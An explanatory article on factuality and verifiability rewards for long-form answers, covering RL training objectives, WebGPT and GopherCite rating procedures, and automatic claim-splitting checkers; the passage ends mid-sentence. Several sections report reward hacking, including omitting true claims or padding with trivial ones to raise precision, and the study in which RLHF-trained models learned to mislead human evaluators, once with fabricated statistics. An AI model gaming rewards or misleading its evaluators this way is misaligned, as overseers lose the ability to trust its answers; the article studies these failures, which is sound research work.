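# Factuality and verifiability rewards for long-form answers

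## Support, truth and how a reward trains a model

Developers use factuality and verifiability rewards to train language models to write accurate answers. After a model's first training on large amounts of text, developers can adjust it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a person or program gives it a score called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A factuality reward should measure how far the claims in an answer are true, and a verifiability reward how far a reader could confirm them from sources. Human raters supplied the first such rewards. Later ones come from automatic checkers, which build on methods such as FActScore that split an answer into claims and look for evidence on each.

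Long answers are hard to grade. A grader can check a sum against the correct result or run a program to see whether it works, but there is no such test for a four-paragraph answer about a person or a building. Two good answers may share few facts, so grading against a single reference answer would count true claims as errors if the reference left them out. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on six sets of fact-seeking questions. Its answers contained on average 23.5 claims that an automatic checker accepted and 22.1 that it did not. A single grade for about 45 claims doesn't show which ones failed. They argue that having a second language model judge the whole answer from memory would not solve the problem, because such judges are prone to the same false statements. The remaining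 option is to check each claim against evidence, though this tests whether the evidence supports the claim, which is different from whether the claim is true.

### Factuality, verifiability, attribution and entailment

A *claim* is a single statement, taken from an answer, that someone could check on its own. *Factuality* is how far an answer's claims are true of the world. *Verifiability* is how far a reader could confirm the answer from the sources that come with it or that a search turns up. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) borrowed the word from Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources to fully support what an article states. They require citations to fully support every statement about the external world, and every citation to support the statement it accompanies. They would ask for a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", because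 what is obvious to one reader may not be to another, and they exempt little beyond a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

*Attribution* means linking a claim to a passage that is meant to support it, though a citation may point to a page about something else entirely. In 2022, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard for judging whether the passage supports the claim, called "Attributable to Identified Sources". As Liu and colleagues apply it, the judge puts "according to this source" in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary hearer would agree, given the question and the rest of the answer. The context matters because "It closed in 1988" cannot be judged until the hearer knows what "it" is. The verdict is yes or no, so a page that supports only half of a statement fails, but several pages can pass together. For example, a sentence on the health benefits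 of cycling can draw on one page about the heart and another about cholesterol.

A claim that passes is *supported*, meaning that the passage as written fully backs it. The passage does not have to be correct. For example, "According to this page, the tower is 31 metres high" is supported if the page gives that height, even if the height is wrong.

*Entailment* is the relation in which a passage, taken as true, makes a claim true. Automatic checkers can test for this relation, which comes from older research on natural language inference. Under the definitions in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a premise entails a hypothesis when a reader can infer the hypothesis from it, and contradicts the hypothesis when a reader can infer its negation. Many passages neither entail nor contradict a given claim.

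*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints guidelines under which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. The text must support the whole hypothesis, but the hypothesis need not entail the text. The guidelines accept very probable inferences and allow common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. Even careful human readers can therefore disagree about a borderline claim.

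### An invented lighthouse

Suppose someone asks a model about a lighthouse, and the model's answer contains five statements. A checker then retrieves a few passages.

| Statement in the answer | True? | What the retrieved passages contain | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's name | Yes | Nothing about the designer | No |
| Completed in 1871 | Yes | A passage that gives 1871 | Yes |
| 31 m high | No | One page with a height: 31 m, which is wrong | Yes |
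| Closed in 1988 | No | A passage that contradicts this | No |
| "One of the finest on the coast" | Opinion | Nothing relevant | Not a checkable claim |

Two of the four claims are true, the designer's name and the completion date. Two have support, the completion date and the height. Factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims the checker extracted, is therefore 2/4, and the share of true claims is also 2/4. The checker was wrong about half the claims, but comparing only these totals would make it look perfect. If it had also extracted the opinion as a claim and found no support for it, precision would have dropped to 2/5 with no change in accuracy.

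The designer's name and the closing date both lack support, but a reader should treat them differently. One passage gives evidence against the closing date. The only evidence against the name is that a few passages don't mention it, and those passages may not be about designers.

### How a score changes the policy

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For any question, it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training loop. The policy samples answers to a question from the training set, and the reward process scores them. The algorithm then computes which small changes to the model's parameters would make each sampled answer more probable. It applies those changes in proportion to how much better the answer scored than expected, or reverses them if the answer scored worse. A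 precision of 0.5 may be excellent on an obscure question and poor on an easy one, so most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the *advantage*.

The reward usually applies to the answer as a whole. Unless the algorithm has a way to divide the credit, it credits every token equally, so if a high-scoring answer gives the right date and the wrong height, both become more likely. Training can separate the two only by comparing many answers, some with the wrong height and some without, and only if the checker scores those answers differently.

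Left to itself, this loop can carry the policy a long way from the model that developers started with, and damage abilities that the reward does not measure. The usual safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the resulting objective in its standard form:

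$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the choice of $\beta$ can materially change the final model's behaviour. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models switch the penalty off.

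The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have precisions of 1/2 and 2/3. The higher-scoring answer becomes 1.18 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and 5.3 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. A small error by the checker can therefore cause a large change in what the model writes if $\beta$ is low and training runs long enough to approach the solution.

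### Offline and on-policy training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from that solution. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward through the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same question, so DPO can learn directly from pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

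$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy, compared with the reference model, gives more probability to the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

In this basic form, DPO is *offline* training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of answers scored beforehand. To build such a set for factuality, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, ran a checker on all of them, and kept the pair with the widest gap in factual precision. The gap had to exceed 0.1, and the two lengths had to be within about 10 per cent of each other. Without the length limit, the preferred answers would tend to be the shorter ones, and the policy would learn to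 write short answers.

Lambert says leading developers still use offline training because it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. He also notes that training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers, the rejected one further, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Some researchers suspect that this probability shifts to text found in neither answer. For factuality, that would make the model more likely to give answers no checker has seen.

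*On-policy* training uses answers that the policy writes during training, so the checker scores the model's current behavior, including new mistakes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in the early large systems. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits each update by clipping. If a token has already become, say, 1.2 times as likely as when the policy wrote the answer, a good score doesn't raise its probability further in that round. Clipping applies to each update separately, while the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model in total. PPO requires a lot of computation because it samples answers repeatedly and trains a value model.

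Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n).$$

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use this version. Chen, Asai and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get similar rewards.

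In an example GRPO step on the lighthouse question, factual precision is the reward, and the policy samples four answers: the original and three that each leave out one claim.

| Sampled answer | Reward (share supported) | Advantage | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims | 2/4 | −0.04 | 2/4 |
| Without the designer's name | 2/3 | +0.13 | 1/3 |
| Without the height | 1/3 | −0.21 | 2/3 |
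| Without the closing date | 2/3 | +0.13 | 2/3 |

Training rightly pushes the policy towards leaving out the closing date, but it pushes just as hard towards leaving out the designer's name, which was true. It pushes hardest against the answer that omits the false height. The policy would learn something different if the checker gave a different kind of verdict. Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, only the last answer scores 1. Including the designer's name does not lower the reward, and the false height still passes. They call their reward a "proxy for true factual correctness", which describes any reward of this kind.

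*Reward hacking* is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend it. In the table, sampling happened to produce an answer without the designer's name, the checker scored it above the original, and the update made such answers more likely. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it grows with distance from the reference model whether or not the answers improve. A cruder way to raise the reward is to say very little. An answer that stated only the completion date would have a factual precision of 1/1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw another crude form in an early model. When they asked it who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

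A careful person would catch most of these problems, but on-policy training needs many judgements quickly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled four answers to each of roughly 4,000 questions, and they cite an estimate of $4 for a human check of one long answer. At that rate, checking every answer once would cost about $64,000, and the training machines would sit idle while people read. Training therefore uses an automated checker instead. A person who reads the lighthouse answer alongside the passages can see that "one of the finest on the coast" is an opinion and that a passage supports the date 1871. They may also doubt the page that gives the height, would not conclude that the designer's name is wrong just because a few passages don't mention it, and can tell whether any of this is what the questioner wanted. Which of these judgements can an automated checker make during training?

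## Human fact-checking as a training signal

The first systems trained to cite their sources relied on paid people for these judgements. Two of them, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, are now outdated because they were built on models from 2020 and 2021. But their designers recorded in detail what they asked people to do, which is the work an automatic checker would take over. In both projects, people compared answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

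### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and copy passages. After browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer and cited the passages it had copied. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

The passages were there partly for the raters' benefit. Checking a bare claim takes research, often expertise, and two people may reach different conclusions. The raters therefore didn't have to research anything themselves. They judged whether a reliable reference backed each claim or whether it was common knowledge, a looser test than that of Liu and colleagues, who want a source even for the obvious. The full procedure for a pair of answers ran as follows:

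1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer with its references, and rate how trustworthy those references are.
3. Mark each claim for how much support it has and whether it bears on the question.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Compare the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
6. Say which is better overall, on a five-point scale.

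In the last step, raters were supposed to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer addressed the core of the question. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73 per cent of the time.

Training used only the final verdict from step 6, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. If a rater marked the one bad claim in an answer, the reward model received only the preference for the other answer. Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the other marks, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final verdict in nine out of ten comparisons.

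The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices through

$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_A \text{ to } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big).$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, a rater is expected to prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. After training on about 16,000 comparisons, the model could score new answers without a person. The researchers used its score as the reward for PPO. They also tried a simpler method, sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Raters preferred these best-of-64 answers 68 per cent of the time over answers from a model trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and preferred the PPO model's answers over the same baseline 58 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including that reinforcement learning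 more easily exploits the reward model's errors.

Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The first comparison used the same rating procedure as the training data, so it shows that the model learned what these raters liked, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on ELI5, but did not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

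### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave raters less to check in each judgement. Their model, GopherCite, sent the question to Google Search, read the results, and wrote an answer followed by a single quotation from one page. The software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so raters didn't have to check whether the model had made it up.

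Raters saw a question and two answers, each split into a claim and its supporting quotation. They judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation *supported* it. A quotation counted as support only if it convinced them, without further information, that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred, with ties allowed.

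An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that made the same claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why the seeds are there. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Catholic church and a listed monument. That answer was plausible but unsupported, because the passage didn't show that the cathedral was the city's most famous building.

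Menick and colleagues kept only contractors whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85 per cent of a test set. Answers that raters found both plausible and supported became examples for the model to imitate. The researchers also trained a reward model on preferences from 33,242 rated pairs, and had it predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Like the raters, it was given the quotation without the rest of the page. The researchers used its scores for reinforcement learning and for choosing among samples, then had people rate the new model's answers. They ran this cycle six times, so the labels roughly matched what the policy was writing at each stage.

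The researchers ran their tests on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on ELI5. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of well-rated answers, one sample | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one sample | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best system, choosing among samples | 80.0% | 66.9% |

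On Natural Questions, the dataset's own human answers and evidence reached 83.5 per cent, so the best system came close to them. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and the ELI5 set kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which probably favoured questions with a quotable source. Much of the improvement came from using the reward model to pick the best of 16 or 64 samples. When GopherCite also used the reward model to decline the roughly 30 per cent of questions on which its answers scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90 per cent on Natural Questions and 80 per cent on ELI5.

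Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 per cent of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent were truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters had instructions not to accept an answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they saw the problem, yet they marked both answers as supported.

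Requiring a quotation made such answers likely. Nobody publishes a page to deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model has little to quote in support of the true answer. Even a quotation from a factual page can mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quotation cannot tell what the model left out. Nakano and colleagues had the same concern about WebGPT, because its training rewarded references that raters would find convincing, even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence.

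WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75 per cent of its answers true. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to favour reliable sources. GopherCite accepted pages from anywhere, but the two systems differed in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test that explanation.

### When useful answers have poor citations

A cheaper alternative would be to ask people only whether an answer is helpful. Liu and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement in early 2023, when they put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, four search engines that write cited answers. Annotators first rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, then checked its sentences and citations.

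The average usefulness rating was 4.5 out of 5, but citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences, and only 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5 per cent) but the lowest usefulness rating (4.34), while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6 per cent) and the highest rating (4.62). Nearly nine in ten of YouChat's sentences lacked full support from their citations.

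Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness. Calculating the correlation from the four engines' averages gives the same number, so it rests on four data points, with usefulness ratings that differ by less than 0.3 of a point, and can't establish a general law. They explain the correlation by noting that engines with accurate citations tended to copy or closely paraphrase the cited page. Copied text is nearly always supported, whether or not it answers the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question.

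A reward based on perceived usefulness could therefore favour an engine like YouChat, while one based on citation accuracy alone could favour answers that copy irrelevant text. WebGPT's raters had to combine usefulness and citation accuracy in a single judgement, while GopherCite's raters judged plausibility and support separately.

### Training against fallible judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model on a reward derived from human judgement affects that judgement. They used tasks with known correct answers so that they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

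In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and the reward was 1 if a program passed two very simple tests. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

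The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 computing and engineering students for the second. For each task they sampled 250 questions and had the recruits judge the model's answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

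| Reward in training | Change in approval | False positive rate, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. In the first row, people judging the trained model made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They tried at least as hard as they did with the untrained model. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent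 slightly longer on the trained model's code.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its evidence was more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." GopherCite's word-for-word quotations would have prevented that fabrication, but not the model's habit of picking real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer.

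For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment used small models of about seven billion parameters, and evaluators had three minutes, which is short for a passage of that length. They did not search the web or check a long answer claim by claim. Each gave one verdict on the whole answer, and Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be more robust. WebGPT's raters had more time and could mark individual claims, but those marks were not used to train the reward model.

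### What it would cost to keep people in the loop

The $4 estimate for checking one long answer comes from *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies written by three AI systems. One group corrected a machine-made list of the facts in each biography, typically 26 to 41, and another checked each fact against Wikipedia. If wages made up the whole $4, checking a biography took between 10 and 16 minutes.

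At $4 per answer, checking all 16,000 answers in the training run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would cost $64,000 and take between 2,600 and 4,300 hours. Liu and colleagues paid only $1 per cited answer, for about four minutes' work, because the answers came with sources and annotators judged whole sentences. At that rate, checking the 16,000 answers would cost $16,000 and take about 1,070 hours. Both are 2023 prices for general annotators, and doctors or lawyers would charge more. Even so, a large developer could afford $64,000 for a training run.

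The delay is harder to reduce by spending more. In on-policy training, the policy can't update until its latest answers are scored, and it must update before generating the next ones. Suppose each update uses 32 questions, or 128 answers, so the run needs 125 updates. With 50 people checking, some must check three answers per update, which takes 30 to 48 minutes. The whole run would take about 60 to 100 hours of checking, or roughly eight to twelve working days. Hiring 128 people, one for each answer, would still leave 20 to 33 hours of waiting, because each update would have to wait for at least one full check. Slow or unavailable checkers would add to that time.

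Developers also usually train a model more than once. If they change the learning rate, the weight on answer length or the starting model, the policy writes different answers that the old verdicts don't cover. Fact-checking ten runs would cost $640,000 at Min and colleagues' price, and developers would have to wait for new verdicts each time.

WebGPT and GopherCite avoided this by collecting labels first and using a reward model in place of the raters during training. Several runs can then reuse the same labels. But the reward model scores a new claim without looking anything up. It relies on the answer, the evidence provided with it, and patterns in past ratings, and those patterns become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the ones people rated. GopherCite addressed this with repeated rounds of rating, which required more human work.

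A checker that searches for evidence on each new answer doesn't depend on old ratings in the same way, but it has to be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that even an automatic checker was too slow for on-policy training when it took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the average to under five seconds.

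## Splitting an answer into claims and finding evidence

An automatic checker has three parts. A splitter turns the answer into a list of claims, a search step collects passages for each claim, and a judging model decides whether the passages support it. The splitter and the search step determine which claims and passages the judging model receives, so they can change an answer's score even if the judging model makes no errors.

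Suppose the lighthouse answer read: "The lighthouse at Farrow Point, a James Orr design completed in 1871, is 31 metres high. It is one of the finest on the coast. It closed in 1988." As before, the passages support the completion date and the height, though the height is wrong. They contradict the closing date and don't mention the designer.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies. It uses a language model to break each sentence into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and then checks each fact against Wikipedia. They chose small units because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues consider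 these assumptions reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for nuanced or debatable subjects.

FActScore leaves pronouns in its claims. A checker can verify "It closed in 1988" if it is given the right Wikipedia article, but the claim is useless as a web search because it doesn't name what closed. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search, so its claims have to make sense alone. It splits the answer with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites each claim to replace vague references, and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. A model then writes a search query for each remaining claim and refines it based on the results.

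The extra steps are slow, and the relevance check makes mistakes. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, report that processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. They also ran SAFE's splitter on five texts and got 211 claims. The relevance check removed 11 per cent of them, but 58 per cent of the removed claims were relevant. The test was small, and the researchers were proposing a rival method.

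VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or identity a reader needs to recognise it. VeriScore reads each sentence together with the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a Google search query and takes the titles and short text snippets of up to ten results as evidence.

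Following these rules, the three methods might extract the claims below. The table assumes that SAFE's relevance check removes nothing.

| Part of the answer | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | James Orr designed the lighthouse | James Orr designed the lighthouse at Farrow Point | Same as SAFE |
| Completion | The lighthouse dates from 1871 | The lighthouse at Farrow Point dates from 1871 | Same as SAFE |
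| Height | The lighthouse is 31 metres high | The lighthouse at Farrow Point is 31 metres high | Same as SAFE |
| Opinion | It is one of the finest on the coast | The lighthouse at Farrow Point is one of the finest on the coast | No claim |
| Closure | It closed in 1988 | The lighthouse at Farrow Point closed in 1988 | Same as SAFE |
| Supported / extracted | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/4 |

Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check and told raters to favour lists with little or no unverifiable content, the kind VeriScore was designed to produce.

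### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Let $T$ be the number of claims the splitter extracts and $S$ the number that the judge finds supported. The usual scores are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K},$$

with $F_1@K$ set to zero when $S = 0$. $P$ is factual precision. $R_K$, recall at $K$, stands in for completeness, because nobody can list every fact that a good long answer might include. An answer with $K$ or more supported claims gets full marks for recall. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low.

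Suppose $K = 5$ for the lighthouse question. The table uses VeriScore's claim list.

| Answer | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | $R_5$ | $F_1@5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Completion date only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Without the designer's name | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Original plus "The lighthouse is a building" | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Adding recall fixes one problem with precision, because the one-claim answer now scores lowest. But leaving out the designer's name still raises the score, even though the name was correct, and adding a pointless claim raises it even more.

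The formula also depends heavily on $K$. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a given category, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is a lower threshold. If the median lighthouse answer had five claims, three of them supported, the original answer would score 0.44 under the first rule and 0.57 under the second. *TriQua* (2026) reports only precision, because choosing $K$ adds a subjective judgement.

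Neither rule checks *which* facts an answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. Its precision is high, and its recall at $K$ would be high too if it made enough supported claims about other matters.

### How claim size changes the score

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". A splitter could produce one claim for each state, or it could go further, to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

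The lighthouse answer's precision can range from 0 to 67 per cent depending on how it is split, even with the same text and evidence. If the checker treats whole sentences as claims and skips the opinion, precision is 0/2, because nothing supports the designer's name in the first sentence and a passage contradicts the last. Splitting the answer into four claims gives 2/4. A splitter that also extracted "There is a lighthouse at Farrow Point" and "The lighthouse has a height" would give 4/6.

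Judges can make mistakes on large claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the judge repeatedly accepted multi-part claims when the evidence supported only part of them. Splitting a sentence into very small claims can lose its point. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a leading martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that one led to the other.

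Smaller claims do not reliably make verdicts more accurate either. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that splitting improved results in some earlier studies and worsened them in others. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four atomic facts barely changed GPT-4's performance but multiplied the time and cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Splitting helped when each small claim came with its own matching evidence, but when they all shared the evidence gathered for the original claim, it brought no improvement on two of the datasets and could make results worse.

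When a checker used for training splits an answer into claims, it should also search for evidence on each claim separately, as SAFE and VeriScore do. Developers can't compare precision scores from two checkers that split answers differently, even if both use the same judge.

### Claims that go missing or lose their context

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters, all run with GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their own method, Claimify, skips a sentence if its meaning is still ambiguous in context. Another, DnD, splits sentences and restores missing context in a single prompt. They measured whether the original text entailed the extracted claims, how many of the verifiable details the claims covered, and how many unverifiable details the splitter left out.

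| Splitter | Claims extracted | Entailed by the text | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore avoids opinions but misses 44 per cent of the details it should check. In training, a false statement among those details would not lower the policy's reward. SAFE misses far fewer details but also extracts most of the unverifiable material, so harmless opinions lower an answer's precision. About one in nine of the claims DnD extracts doesn't follow from the answer, so the policy could lose reward for something it never wrote. Claimify has the best balance, but its designers also designed the test, and they used only one dataset and one model.

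Other studies suggest that splitting errors are common but often minor. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary questions, a manual review found problems in 11 of 120 splits, but correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. Such errors are less of a concern for a benchmark that averages many answers than for GRPO, which compares a handful of answers to the same question, because an error in one answer's claim list can change how those answers rank.

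Lost context can also reverse a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the splitter extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes healthcare regulation, which makes the claim look false.

To measure this, they had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for between 11.5 and 13.5 per cent of claims, depending on the splitter and search engine. When it changed, the shorter claim usually passed and the fuller one failed, so missing context let weak claims through more often than it blocked good ones. An automatic judge gave all the verdicts, so these figures measure how sensitive the checker is to context, not how often it is wrong.

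In another 7 to 10 per cent of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If it were shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a John Miller who designs buildings could support it. The reward would be correct, but the evidence would direct readers to the wrong person.

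### Trivial and repeated claims

A splitter that processes an answer sentence by sentence doesn't detect when two claims have the same meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested in *CORE* how much this can inflate precision. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious statements such as "he is a person". They trained another version to repeat easy facts in different words and to list several alternatives when uncertain.

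Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore precision of 54 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for its trivial ones and 78 per cent for its repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82 per cent with trivial statements. With SAFE, Mistral's trivial and repetitive biographies still scored higher (85 and 81 per cent) than its normal ones (62 per cent).

CORE adds a filter between the splitter and the search step. It gives each claim $c$ a weight that depends on how surprising the claim is to someone who knows only a set $H$ of statements true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists":

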